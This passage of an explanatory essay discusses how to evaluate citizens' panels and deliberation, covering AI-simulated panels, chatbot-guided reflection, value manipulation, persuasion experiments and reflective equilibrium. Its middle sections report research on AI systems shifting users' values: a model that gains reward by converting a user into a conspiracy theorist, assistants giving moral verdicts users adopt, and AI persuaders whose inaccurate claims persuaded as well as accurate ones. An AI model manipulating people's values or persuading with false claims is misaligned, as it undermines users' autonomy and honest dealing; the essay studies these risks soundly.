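By this measure, the agents talked roughly as well as people, but their index rose less than a third as much. Even that small rise is uncertain, because it is significant in one statistical test but its confidence interval (−0.004 to 0.076) includes zero. Flechtner found no reliable effect with the short instruction.

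Results also varied by topic. The agents did best on the bridge in Fremantle, where their index rose by about 0.24, but it fell on begging in Uppsala and health care reform in Switzerland. Flechtner concludes that models do better on practical questions than on ethically contested ones. This is plausible, but the differences between individual topics aren't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

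Diversity here is the average distance between two members' complete sets of answers. The agents started with about a third of the diversity that people did. People's answers became slightly more alike during deliberation, while the agents' became slightly less alike. In the transcripts, the agents mostly elaborated on a position they already shared. Five copies of one model with identical instructions unsurprisingly start with low diversity. Groups of models from different companies are a fairer test, and their diversity reached about 9.5, still only half the human figure.

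Flechtner then tried to create diversity in a smaller study of 60 discussions. For three topics, he sorted the real assembly members into five clusters by their considerations, had a model describe each cluster's outlook, and assigned each agent one to adopt. Starting diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human level, but the index didn't improve. The agents came to agree more about considerations but not about policies, whereas human assemblies on those topics had come to agree more about both, especially policies.

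Flechtner takes this to mean that the agents adjusted their reasons to fit their policies, but the evidence for that is weak. If they had done so successfully, their reasons and policies should have become more consistent, and the index should have risen. The instructions also told each agent to adopt its viewpoint "consistently" in both the discussion and the surveys, so an agent that kept its policy ranking may just have been following instructions. A better test would give the agents starting views and leave them free to change those views.

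The results still count against treating a simulated panel as a substitute for a real one, at least with these models and instructions. They are less informative about using models to help people deliberate. Flechtner accepts uses such as translation, summaries and prompts for reflection, where people still judge the reasons themselves. He is more doubtful about the Habermas Machine, because participants' preference for its statements doesn't show whether they understood each other better. Giving participants a DRI survey before and after they use it would help test whether they did.

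### Reflection before discussion

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, researchers, mainly at Google DeepMind, tested one such prompt for reflection. The 1,173 Americans in the final sample first read a short briefing on one of three policies: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, work requirements for Medicaid, or live facial recognition by the police. For the next seven minutes, some participants talked to a chatbot that asked what they believed, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing on their own, and a third set watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy by text in 391 groups of three.

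Groups that had talked to the chatbot scored higher on an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index. About 62% of them scored above the median group in the video condition. Writing alone made no detectable difference. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members had disagreed beforehand, which makes sense, since preparing for disagreement is of little use when members already agree.

The same language model, Gemma, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions. If participants picked up some of the chatbot's phrasing, Gemma may have given them higher scores for it. The researchers compared Gemma's scores with another model's and with human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement. That makes a large bias unlikely, but having people score every discussion without knowing its condition would be a better test.

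The chatbot also affected when people revised their opinions. During the seven minutes, 30% of its users changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23% of those who wrote alone and 17% of those who watched the video. The video group then shifted more during the discussion, and by the end all three groups had shifted by similar amounts, between 0.73 and 0.79 points on a seven-point scale. This fits Goodin and Niemeyer's finding that much of the change can happen before the formal discussion. An evaluator who wants to find out which part of a procedure changed members' minds therefore also has to survey them between its stages.

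Discussion narrowed the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group under all three conditions, by 0.56 points after the chatbot, 0.45 after writing and 0.37 after the video. But these figures can't show whether members had found a shared way of looking at the policy or had just compromised. Adding a DRI survey to the same experiment could show which. Each group would have only three pairs of members, as with the vegan, the vet and the farmer, so its score would be very noisy, but with about 130 groups in each condition the averages would be worth comparing.

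## Telling learning from manipulation when values change

Suppose 30% of a panel's members start out thinking that a pig's comfort should count for more than cheap bacon, and 90% think so by the end. If the organisers ask whether the meetings improved the members' judgement, most of the 90% will probably say yes, because they believe the meetings led them to the right view. People who had just been indoctrinated would say the same. High satisfaction, such as the 89% who thought their value had ended up in a fair position in the trial of Moral Graph Elicitation, therefore can't show whether people learned something or were manipulated.

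The evaluator can't check a value for accuracy as she could a factual belief, so she has to look at how the value changed. Roughly, learning works through a person's judgement, while manipulation bypasses or impairs it.

### Adaptive preferences

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The social theorist Jon Elster took this as his model in *Sour Grapes* (1983). He called a preference adaptive if a process that the person neither chooses nor notices has shifted it to fit what she can get. A Stoic who trains himself not to want what he can't have is different, because he directs the change himself.

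Adaptation can look like learning, but Elster suggests a way to separate them. Suppose a man moves from the country to the city and comes to prefer city life. If he moves back and soon prefers the country again, he was probably just getting used to wherever he lived. If he still misses the city, he probably learned something about it.

Approval afterwards is weak evidence partly because people may be content only because they have lowered their hopes. Members who hear on the first day that parliament will never ban the export of piglets may gradually stop wanting a ban and leave happy with a proposal for more straw. An evaluator could ask them how they would rank an export ban if parliament were open to one. If the ban rises to the top, their contentment is poor evidence of what they value.

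Still, adaptation isn't always a defect. A pianist who fails to become a soloist and grows to love teaching has adapted, but it would be odd to call her love of teaching false. *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), by the philosopher Donald Bruckner, makes a case for such preferences. So finding that people adapted is a reason to look more closely at what happened to them, but it doesn't settle whether anything went wrong.

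### Christman's test and Ammann's

In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), the political philosopher John Christman proposed judging whether a desire is autonomous by looking at how it developed. On his account, a person holds a desire autonomously if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended to it. Her lack of resistance mustn't result from anything that impairs self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Under these extra conditions, a desire isn't autonomous if a cult member watches his own indoctrination and welcomes it because the cult has damaged his ability to reflect.

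The same change in a panel member's view might be learning or manipulation, depending on how it came about. If she came to favour larger animal pens after a briefing that left out what they cost, she would probably have resisted had she noticed the omission. If a farmer had set out the costs and she still changed her mind, she would have had little to resist. But nobody can observe what she would have done, and if asked, she can only answer as someone whose view has already changed.

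People also resist influences that turn out to be good for them. A boy who hates violin practice may grow up to love music, but he would have resisted if he had noticed how his parents were shaping his taste. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), Christman changed his condition to require that the person would not feel alienated from the trait if they reflected on how it developed. The adult violinist meets this condition, but it gives more authority to the later self's approval, and a thorough enough indoctrination produces people who don't feel alienated from the traits it instilled.

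Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, puts more weight on who controls the process as it happens. In *Premise one* (2023), Ammann opens a series on value change by arguing that human values are malleable. Ammann's workshop paper *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* adds that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change.

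Ammann illustrates the difference with people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening and going to concerts until he hears what others hear in it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, so the merits of jazz can't explain why only Elsa's change seems wrong. Ammann argues that the difference is that Daniel directed the process and could have slowed it, stopped it or changed course. Finley, who becomes obsessed after a recommendation system suggests one jazz video after another, falls between the two. Nobody coerces Finley, but the company behind the system has its own reasons for keeping Finley watching.

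This account is useful to an evaluator mainly because she can observe most of what it requires, such as whether members could leave without embarrassment, call another witness, or ask for an extra day. It rules out some good changes, as when a drinker checks into a clinic that won't let him out for a month. Ammann accepts this because doing without the criterion seems riskier. It is less clear how the account should classify a lonely man whose own reading leads him to join an extremist movement. He directs every step himself and could stop at any time, yet few people would say he was learning.

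It is also unclear whether anyone can direct such a change. Callard (2018) argues in *The Problem of Self-Creation* that new values either continue a person's old ones or they don't. If they do, Daniel is only working out who he already was, and if they don't, something other than Daniel changed him. Callard's solution is that Daniel's first dutiful evenings at the jazz club get their point from the value he is trying to acquire. This seems right about Daniel, but it means that his earlier self can't fully explain why the evenings are worthwhile.

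### The earlier self or the later self

Someone deciding whether to become a parent faces the same difficulty, because having a child may change what she values. The blog essay *Choosing for Changing Selves I* asks whether she should decide by her present values, the ones she will have when she lives with the result, or something else. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formulates this problem mathematically for designers of AI systems.

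Designers usually give an AI system one reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which scores taking action *a* in state *s* and ending up in state *s*′. Carroll and colleagues instead use a family of functions *R*<sub>θ</sub>, where θ stands for the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions at a given time. In their model, the system's actions can change θ. They call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of acting is best under every θ the person could come to have.

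In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently scores this exposure at −100, but once it has turned him into a conspiracy theorist, he scores further exposure at +100. A system that adds up the scores he gives at each step loses 100 on the first step, recovers it on the second and gains from the third onwards. So if it plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

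Whether it is safer to side with the earlier Bob depends on when the designers record his preferences. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep him one, and will push him back if he comes to his senses. The earlier self can also want something that makes the later self miserable. Derek, an example Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system designed to serve his original ambition would encourage him to keep writing anyway.

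Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of whose evaluation should count:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The self at each moment | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| The final self | Ignores every earlier self, so it rewards influence even more |
| The initial self | Can lock in old values, or satisfy them at the later self's expense |
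| The selves the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| The self at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter how the person changes | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| The self at each moment, with an AI that plans one step ahead | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| One privileged self, such as an ideally informed one | Somebody has to choose it |
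| Every self who could arise, none of whom may end up worse off than if the AI had done nothing | Doing nothing may be the only option that qualifies |

The last answer is the most cautious, but it fails in Bob's case because any exposure is bad by his current values. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no neat solution. They also note that the same mathematics can describe a story in which the influence seems desirable. If the system instead introduced Bob to opera, which he now hates but would come to love, many people would think it had done him a favour.

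An evaluator can't tell learning from manipulation using only people's ratings before and after. She can learn more by asking members at the start whether they would regard a certain change in their values as an improvement or a loss. If they welcome the change both before and after it happens, there is little to object to unless it leaves somebody worse off. If they object beforehand but approve afterward, she needs evidence about the process that changed their values.

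### Disclosure, swapped speakers and consent

One way to get such evidence is to tell members how the organisers influenced their views and then survey them again. Members might be told who chose the speakers, which arguments were left out of the briefing, and which claims turned out to be false. A member who opposed tail docking because of a film of bitten tails may change her mind when she learns that the film came from one exceptionally bad farm. If she doesn't, her view probably rests on something else that she still accepts.

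This check would miss manipulation by people who also teach their victims to welcome it, such as cult leaders who present doubt as a test of loyalty. Organisers also can't disclose an influence they haven't noticed. And a correct view can fail the check. A man who turned against slavery because he admired a charismatic preacher might waver on hearing that the preacher was a fraud, even though the fraud has no bearing on whether slavery is wrong.

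An evaluator can also vary which side gets the better speaker. She randomly splits people into two groups that hear the same arguments and evidence. The more skilled speaker argues for larger pens in the first group and for the industry in the second. If support for larger pens ends at 62% in the first group and 58% in the second, which side had the better speaker made little difference. If it ends at 80% and 40%, much of the persuasion that seemed to come from the arguments came from the speaker's skill.

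A citizens' panel is too small for this swap. With 15 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 or 30 points, so the evaluator would need several hundred people from outside the panel. The swap also can't reveal a bias that both groups share, such as one caused by a misleading briefing or by an argument that neither speaker mentions. If the two speakers are equally manipulative, the groups may reach the same conclusions, and the swap won't detect the manipulation.

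Asking for consent to each step in advance gives a member's earlier self a say without letting it dictate the result. Before a farm visit or a slaughterhouse film, the organisers can describe it and ask whether each member accepts it as a way of forming her views. The weakness is that small steps can add up to a change a member would have refused. Suppose she would accept a session likely to move her by five points on a 100-point scale, but would refuse a programme likely to move her by 60. If she agrees to twelve such sessions one at a time, she may still move by 60 points, and her values will have changed considerably by the time she consents to the last ones. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking about the whole programme at the start, though the member, like Daniel, may not yet be able to grasp what she is agreeing to.

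Requiring consent can also protect values that ought to change. A slave owner could refuse to listen to anyone who had escaped from slavery, and keep his views without breaking any rule of the procedure. Ammann counts preventing legitimate value change as a problem, along with causing illegitimate change. So a member who refuses should be allowed to miss the session, but the testimony should stay in the programme.

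### Predicting where people will end up

If a person responds only to evidence, she shouldn't be able to predict in which direction the next piece of evidence will move her. If she could, she ought to have moved already. Statisticians call this the martingale property, and for a belief *b* held with probability *p* it states that

$$E[\Delta b \mid b = p] = 0$$

where Δ*b* is the change in the belief. A change may be likely in one direction, but then a less likely change in the other direction must be larger, so that the two cancel out on average.

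Suppose a panel member thinks there is a 60% chance that tail docking causes lasting pain. Tomorrow a vet will report a study that has an 80% chance of finding signs of pain if docking does cause lasting pain, and a 30% chance if it doesn't. The chance of a positive finding is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6. A positive finding should raise her belief to 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8, and a negative one should lower it to 0.12 / 0.4 = 0.3. Her expected belief after the report is therefore 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, the same as her belief now.

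He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used this property to test whether language models reason their way to conclusions or just talk themselves further into their first opinion. Their score is the slope of a line that predicts the change in a belief from its starting value:

$$M = \frac{\sum_i (\Delta b_i - \overline{\Delta b})(b_i - \bar{b})}{\sum_i (b_i - \bar{b})^2}$$

If a member assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to four claims about pigs before the meetings, and 0.1, 0.35, 0.65 and 0.9 afterwards, she has become surer of whatever she already thought. The changes are −0.1, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, and their slope against her starting probabilities is 0.07 / 0.2 = 0.35. A rational reasoner's slope would be close to zero over many claims.

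He and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, all since overtaken by newer ones. The models reasoned about forecasting questions, decisions on scientific papers, and contested opinions from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of their views. Another model judged how confident each was at different points. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of 54 scores were positive. The scores averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for papers and 0.103 for the contested opinions. A score of 0.103 means that a view starting at 0.8 moves up by about 0.05 more than one starting at 0.3, and this can happen again at every step of the reasoning. Instructing the models to think critically hardly helped.

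In forecasting, models with scores further from zero also made worse predictions, which suggests the score measures something that matters. He and colleagues couldn't show the same link for the scientific papers, and the r/ChangeMyView questions have no right answers to compare with. So nobody has validated the score on the questions where it was highest.

The score can also miss manipulation. Suppose a slanted briefing raises all four of the member's probabilities by 0.1. Because the changes are equal, the slope is zero and she appears perfectly rational. An evaluator should therefore check the average change as well as the slope. Even then, a common shift on one topic proves little, since good evidence that docking hurts should move members the same way. The evaluator needs many topics, including some where the evidence should move people in the opposite direction. Careless survey answers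 can also distort the slope. Someone who happened to answer too high the first time will tend to answer lower the second time, which pulls the slope down and can hide real entrenchment.

A more basic difficulty is that the proof behind the martingale property doesn't apply to values. A member's support for larger pens isn't the probability of something that will turn out to be true or false. Some unobjectionable changes are also easy to predict. Most people who are about to have a child can foresee that they will care about it enormously, and they aren't irrational for waiting until it arrives to do so. A member who expects reflection to turn her against tail docking arguably already has a reason to oppose it, if she thinks the reflection will teach her something. If she thinks it will only wear down her resistance, she has a reason not to take part. So a predictable change of values gives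 an evaluator a reason to investigate, but she needs other evidence to decide whether the change was bad.

### How often AI assistants judge for people

A panel lasts a few days, but an AI assistant is always available. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) expected that people might turn to assistants even when choosing life goals. In January 2026, researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere published the first large study of how this can go wrong, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models classify the conversations.

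One of the things they looked for was "value judgment distortion potential", meaning that a user hands moral judgements over to the AI, whose values might then replace her own. The models sorted conversations into four levels:

| Level | What happens in the conversation |
|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives |
| Mild | The user sometimes asks for the AI's opinion on values, but keeps the final say |
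| Moderate | The user regularly relies on the AI to decide what is right or wrong |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI |

Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations reached the severe level. If people had 100 million conversations with a chatbot every day, between 10,000 and 100,000 of them would be severe. Many of the moderate and severe cases were about relationships. Nearly all these users had asked for a verdict, such as whether they were in the wrong, and very few argued when the AI declared a partner "toxic" or told them to leave.

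These figures measure opportunities for distortion. A user who keeps asking whether her boyfriend is treating her badly may get an answer she would have reached on her own. Sharma and colleagues therefore also looked for signs that distortion had happened, such as a user returning to say she regretted taking the advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but none of distorted value judgements.

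That is weak reassurance, as they point out, because they could detect a case only if the user recognised the harm and mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really shifted would usually see nothing to regret, so the method is least able to detect the most successful manipulation. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Developers who train an assistant to earn approval may therefore be training it to give verdicts.

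The model's classification was only roughly accurate. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who always answered "mild" would do the same in all but the severe cases. The scale is still useful for evaluating a panel, because an observer can apply it to a moderator or a chatbot. A moderator who helps members work out how much they care about a pig's comfort does no harm on this scale. If members start asking her whether tail docking is wrong and she tells them, the panel has a problem even if her answer is right.

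### What persuades people in experiments

The AI systems in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied had no instructions to change anyone's mind. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested AI systems that did. Thousands of people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a human or an AI that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants whether they were talking to an AI.

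The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had helped choose the proposals and had spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people 8.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among participants who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. Most of the debaters then came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, but they were still less persuasive than the AI.

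Hackenburg and colleagues found that the length and speed of the AI's replies explained its advantage over coached debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. This explanation is simpler than one an evaluator might suspect, that the AI exploited something personal about each participant. Findings on tailored messages conflict, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026).

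Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why more claims persuade people. Each claim may add a little evidence, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Either would be close to learning. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart, though their other results are discouraging. Inaccurate claims were associated with persuasion about as strongly as accurate ones, and participants who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up.

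The checks would give mixed results here. Participants had agreed to take part and could end the conversation after two exchanges, so they kept some control in Ammann's sense. Disclosing that an AI wrote the messages might change little, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that such labels haven't been found to make messages less persuasive. Telling participants which claims were false would be a much better test. The debaters had also picked the positions they expected to argue most persuasively. If these happened to be the better-supported positions, some of the movement towards them was rational. A swap, in which the same AI argues the opposite case to other people, would test this.

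Most of the effect had faded when the researchers surveyed the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Fading doesn't prove manipulation, because people forget good reasons too. But it means a survey on a panel's last day can greatly overstate the lasting change in its members' views, so an evaluator who can run only one follow-up should probably wait a few months.

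If organisers want an AI system to present one side's case to a panel, they can limit its replies to the length and speed of a human speaker's, and check its claims before the panel reads them. The AI would then be about as persuasive as a well-coached elite debater, so the other side would still need a speaker of similar skill.

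## Checking whether the result depends on the route taken

A panel can hear equally skilled speakers, keep control of its own programme and still reach a conclusion that an equally good panel would have rejected. Perhaps the first member to speak was a pig farmer, or the members settled what larger pens would cost before they discussed what pigs feel. A result is path-dependent if it depends on the starting point or the order of steps, and not only on the reasons available. If similar groups with the same information reach different conclusions, the reasons alone can't explain any one group's conclusion.

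The obvious test for path dependence is to run the procedure again with new members, but a different result could simply reflect who was selected. Suppose 60% of Danes would support larger pens after hearing the evidence, whatever order they heard it in. A randomly chosen panel of 31 would still vote against larger pens about 13% of the time because it happened to include too many opponents, and two such panels would disagree about 22% of the time. So an evaluator needs either many groups or some assurance that the groups began with similar views.

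### The order of decisions

The route can affect the result even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose three panel members vote on three claims: that tail docking causes lasting pain (P), that parliament should ban docking if it causes lasting pain (if P then Q), and that parliament should ban docking (Q).

| Member | P | If P then Q | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Farmer | Yes | No | No |
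| Vet | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's answers are consistent. The farmer thinks docking hurts but bitten tails hurt more, and the vet thinks the pain soon passes. But the majority's answers contradict each other, because anyone who accepts the first two claims has to accept the ban.

If the panel decides the premises first, it accepts both and recommends a ban. If it votes on the ban first, it rejects the ban two to one and later has to reject one of the premises. The panel overrules its majority on whichever claim it decides last. If that is Q, the panel's three answers match the vegan's. If it decides "if P then Q" last, they match the farmer's, and if it decides P last, they match the vet's. So whoever writes the agenda can choose whose complete view the panel adopts, even though everyone votes honestly.

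Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting rule can always produce complete and consistent answers if it allows members any consistent combination of views, gives every member the same weight and treats every claim in the same way. Deciding the premises first breaks the last condition, because the group never votes on Q. Breaking it may be worthwhile, since the panel can then give reasons for its recommendation. But two of the three members oppose the ban that the panel recommends, and the farmer may be much surer that a ban is wrong than he is about either premise.

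An evaluator can check for this problem without a second panel by asking members privately for their answer to each claim and working out the result for every order in which the claims could be decided. With three claims, the problem can't arise if more than two thirds of the members support each majority answer. At least one member must then hold all three answers, so the answers are consistent as long as each member's own views are. The Danish panel's 97% average approval makes this problem unlikely in its final vote, but it doesn't show how earlier decisions narrowed the list of measures put to that vote.

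### Parallel worlds

Because people also respond to one another, a few early opinions can steer everyone who comes later. Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019), in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, tested this on 2,271 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans. They randomly assigned participants to ten separate groups, or "worlds", and asked for their opinions on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as whether to ban cryptocurrencies. Participants didn't know that other worlds existed. In two worlds, people answered without any information about others' opinions. In the other eight, they saw which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far in their own world, and each answer updated what the next person saw.

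Among people who identified strongly with a party, the average gap between the parties was 29 percentage points in the eight worlds with influence and about 10 points in the two without it. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. In two worlds, for example, Democrats favoured a proposal about genetic information and Republicans opposed it, while in two others their positions were reversed. Across all pairs of influence worlds, the party more likely to agree differed 49% of the time, about as often as it would by chance.

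The first ten people to answer made a large difference. Their partisan split on an issue had a correlation of 0.67 with the split among everyone who followed. The split in the worlds without influence correlated less closely with that later split. Macy and colleagues give this correlation as 0.18 in most of their paper and 0.43 in one place, both well below 0.67.

This is good evidence about social influence, but only indirect evidence about deliberation. The participants never talked to each other or heard any reasons. The researchers chose issues on which few people had firm views, and they showed which party was ahead but never by how much. They withheld the margin because in an earlier experiment with music downloads, groups that could see exact popularity figures had slowly drifted back towards what people chose on their own. So the experiment shows that accidents can decide which side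 a group takes, but not how often they do so on a panel that meets for 32 hours.

A second experiment, with 2,310 people, gives tentative evidence that paying attention to the content of an issue can weaken the effect. Participants first picked an explanation for their party's position and then competed for $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree. The researchers expected this to strengthen social influence, but influence weakened instead. This time, the worlds without influence predicted the worlds with influence better than the first ten answers did (0.69 against 0.42). That is mildly encouraging for procedures that ask people for reasons, although these participants were explaining a party's position rather than weighing an argument.

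Deliberative polls could provide more direct evidence, because their organisers already assign participants at random to small groups. Suppose that opinions within each group of 15 have a standard deviation of 30 points on a 100-point scale. If nothing that happened in a group mattered, the groups' average opinions would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 30/√15 = 7.7 points. If the observed figure is 15, the groups themselves contribute a standard deviation of √(15² − 7.7²) = 12.9 points. A looser test of this kind, using the Habermas Machine's online assembly, gave mixed results.

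### Reflective equilibrium

Even someone who thinks alone may reach conclusions that depend on the route she took. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how a person can improve her moral views without a fixed foundation. She adjusts her principles and her judgements about particular cases until they fit together. An evaluator can use the same method to revise her criteria. Nelson Goodman proposed it for logic in 1955, before Rawls applied it to justice.

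The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of rationing medical care by age. Many people at first think this is as bad as rationing by race. Then they notice that everybody ages but people don't change race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently can still treat everyone alike over a whole life. Some conclude that rationing by age is sometimes acceptable.

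If a person only fits her principles to her own judgements, she reaches what Rawls called a narrow equilibrium. One person may end up a utilitarian and another a libertarian. To reach a wide equilibrium, a person must also test her views against rival moral theories and what she knows about people and society. Wide reflection should remove some disagreements, but this description is too loose to tell how many.

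Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, therefore turned the method into a model that a computer can run. In the model, a person has commitments, which are the sentences she accepts, and a theory, which is a set of principles. The model scores them on three measures:

- Account (*A*) is higher the more closely the theory's implications match her commitments.
- Systematicity (*S*) is higher if a few principles imply a lot.
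- Faithfulness (*F*) is higher the more of her original commitments she keeps. Adding new ones costs her nothing.

The total score is a weighted sum,

$$Z = \alpha_A A + \alpha_S S + \alpha_F F$$

where the weights add up to 1. In the main examples, they are 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. The search has two alternating steps. The computer first holds the commitments fixed and finds the theory with the highest score, then holds the theory fixed and finds the commitments with the highest score. It breaks ties at random and stops when neither step changes anything. The score never falls along the way, so the search always ends.

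In one example with seven sentences, sentences 1 and 2 are rival principles. Principle 1 implies sentences 3, 4 and 5 and contradicts 6. Principle 2 implies 5, 6 and 7 and contradicts 4. A person starts out accepting sentences 3 to 7. Similarly, someone might hold some judgements that fit the view that only suffering counts and others that fit the view that animals have a right to live. If she adopts principle 1 and everything it implies, she gives up 6 and 7. Faithfulness is then 1 − (2/7)² = 0.92, the other two measures are at their maximum of 1, and the total is 0.35 + 0.55 + 0.10 × 0.92 = 0.992. If she adopts principle 2, she gives up 3 and 4, and the total is the same. A random choice early in the search decides between the principles, so two people who start with identical views can end up with principles that contradict each other.

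Poor searching isn't the main cause. Beisbart and colleagues started the search from 500 random points, and it reached a state with the highest possible score 95% of the time.

Later simulations measured how often different starting points lead to different ends. They used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two random starting points for each, and counted only equilibria that met the model's strictest conditions. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one such equilibrium, the two equilibria agreed completely in 27%. The share of pairs with compatible commitments still rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. In further simulations that tried every possible starting point, in a typical case, 870 successful starting points led to only 22 different ends. But every sentence was true in at least one of those ends and false in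 another.

These figures describe random sentences, so they don't estimate the chance that two citizens' panels will agree. Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested the model and three variants in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*. They drew no general conclusion about which variant performs best, because the results depended so heavily on details such as the weights and the number of sentences.

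In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which simulated people consider cases one at a time. A person whose intuition about a case conflicts with her principle can change the principle, make it stricter or looser, suppress the intuition, or come back to the case later. When ten people started with different principles, they reached close to ten different equilibria. Even people who shared a principle, the same intuitions and the same order of cases could reach different equilibria, because they resolved conflicts differently. Having more intuitions usually increased the divergence, since it created more conflicts to resolve.

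This model probably exaggerates the effect because a person can never reopen a case once she has accepted or rejected it, so an early choice restricts all later ones. Baumgaertner and Lassiter adopted this rule to make sure that each person would reach an equilibrium. Their simulated people also never talk to each other, and the authors suspect that people who shared information would agree sooner. A panel should therefore let members reopen early decisions, and the evaluator should check whether they ever did.

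### Carlsmith on idealised values

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), questions whether these problems would disappear if people could think for long enough under good enough conditions. He criticises the view that a person should value whatever an idealised version of her would value. Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to the whole of humanity.

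A person can be idealised in many ways. Her ideal self might know every relevant fact, or have lived through many kinds of life, or have spent a thousand years discussing ethics with copies of herself. Carlsmith argues that these procedures may give different results and that nothing obviously makes one of them right. Asking her ideal self which procedure to trust wouldn't settle the question, because she would first have to decide which ideal self to ask. He concludes that hypothetical selves have only as much authority as a person chooses to give them, so she can't leave every choice to them.

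A defender of ideal procedures can assume that all the good ones lead to similar values, as Cotton-Barratt mostly accepts, in which case nobody needs to choose between them. The simulations show that careful reasoning alone doesn't guarantee this convergence. They don't refute the assumption, though, because the simulated people never meet a new argument or talk to anyone who disagrees. A comment in the forum thread *A couple of quick points about “reflective equilibrium”* raises the further possibility that a person's views never settle and keep changing as she goes back over old arguments.

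The other response is to accept several results as permissible. If all the good procedures give the same answer, it is binding, but if their answers differ, a person may follow any of them, just as she may choose between two good careers. *A pluralist perspective on AI Alignment* applies this view to AI. It warns against waiting for moral agreement and suggests having a variety of AI systems that cooperate and watch one another, each trained towards a coherent version of its trainers' own morality.

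Like Gaus's open society, this response works better for choices that people can make separately than for rules that bind everyone. It could also permit almost anything, if good procedures can lead a group to either side of every question, as happened across the full range of starting points in the simulations. It is more useful if good procedures lead to the same answer on some questions. If every version of a panel recommended straw for pigs but only half recommended an export ban, parliament would have a good reason to act on the straw recommendation first.

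### What disagreement between runs means

A moral realist thinks that some moral claims are true whatever anybody thinks of them, so if two panels give incompatible answers to the same moral question, she concludes that at least one is wrong. Suppose that repeated panels recommend an export ban 70% of the time and reject it 30% of the time. Whichever answer is right, the procedure finds it at most 70% of the time. An evaluator who is a realist can therefore set an upper limit on the procedure's reliability without knowing the right answer. She can't set a lower limit from agreement between panels, because they could all be wrong.

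Lasting disagreement could also count against moral realism. Baumgaertner and Lassiter note that the philosopher Michael Smith seems to make convergence among rational inquirers a condition of it. But a few divided panels would hardly test that condition, since 31 people with a few days to deliberate are far from ideal inquirers.

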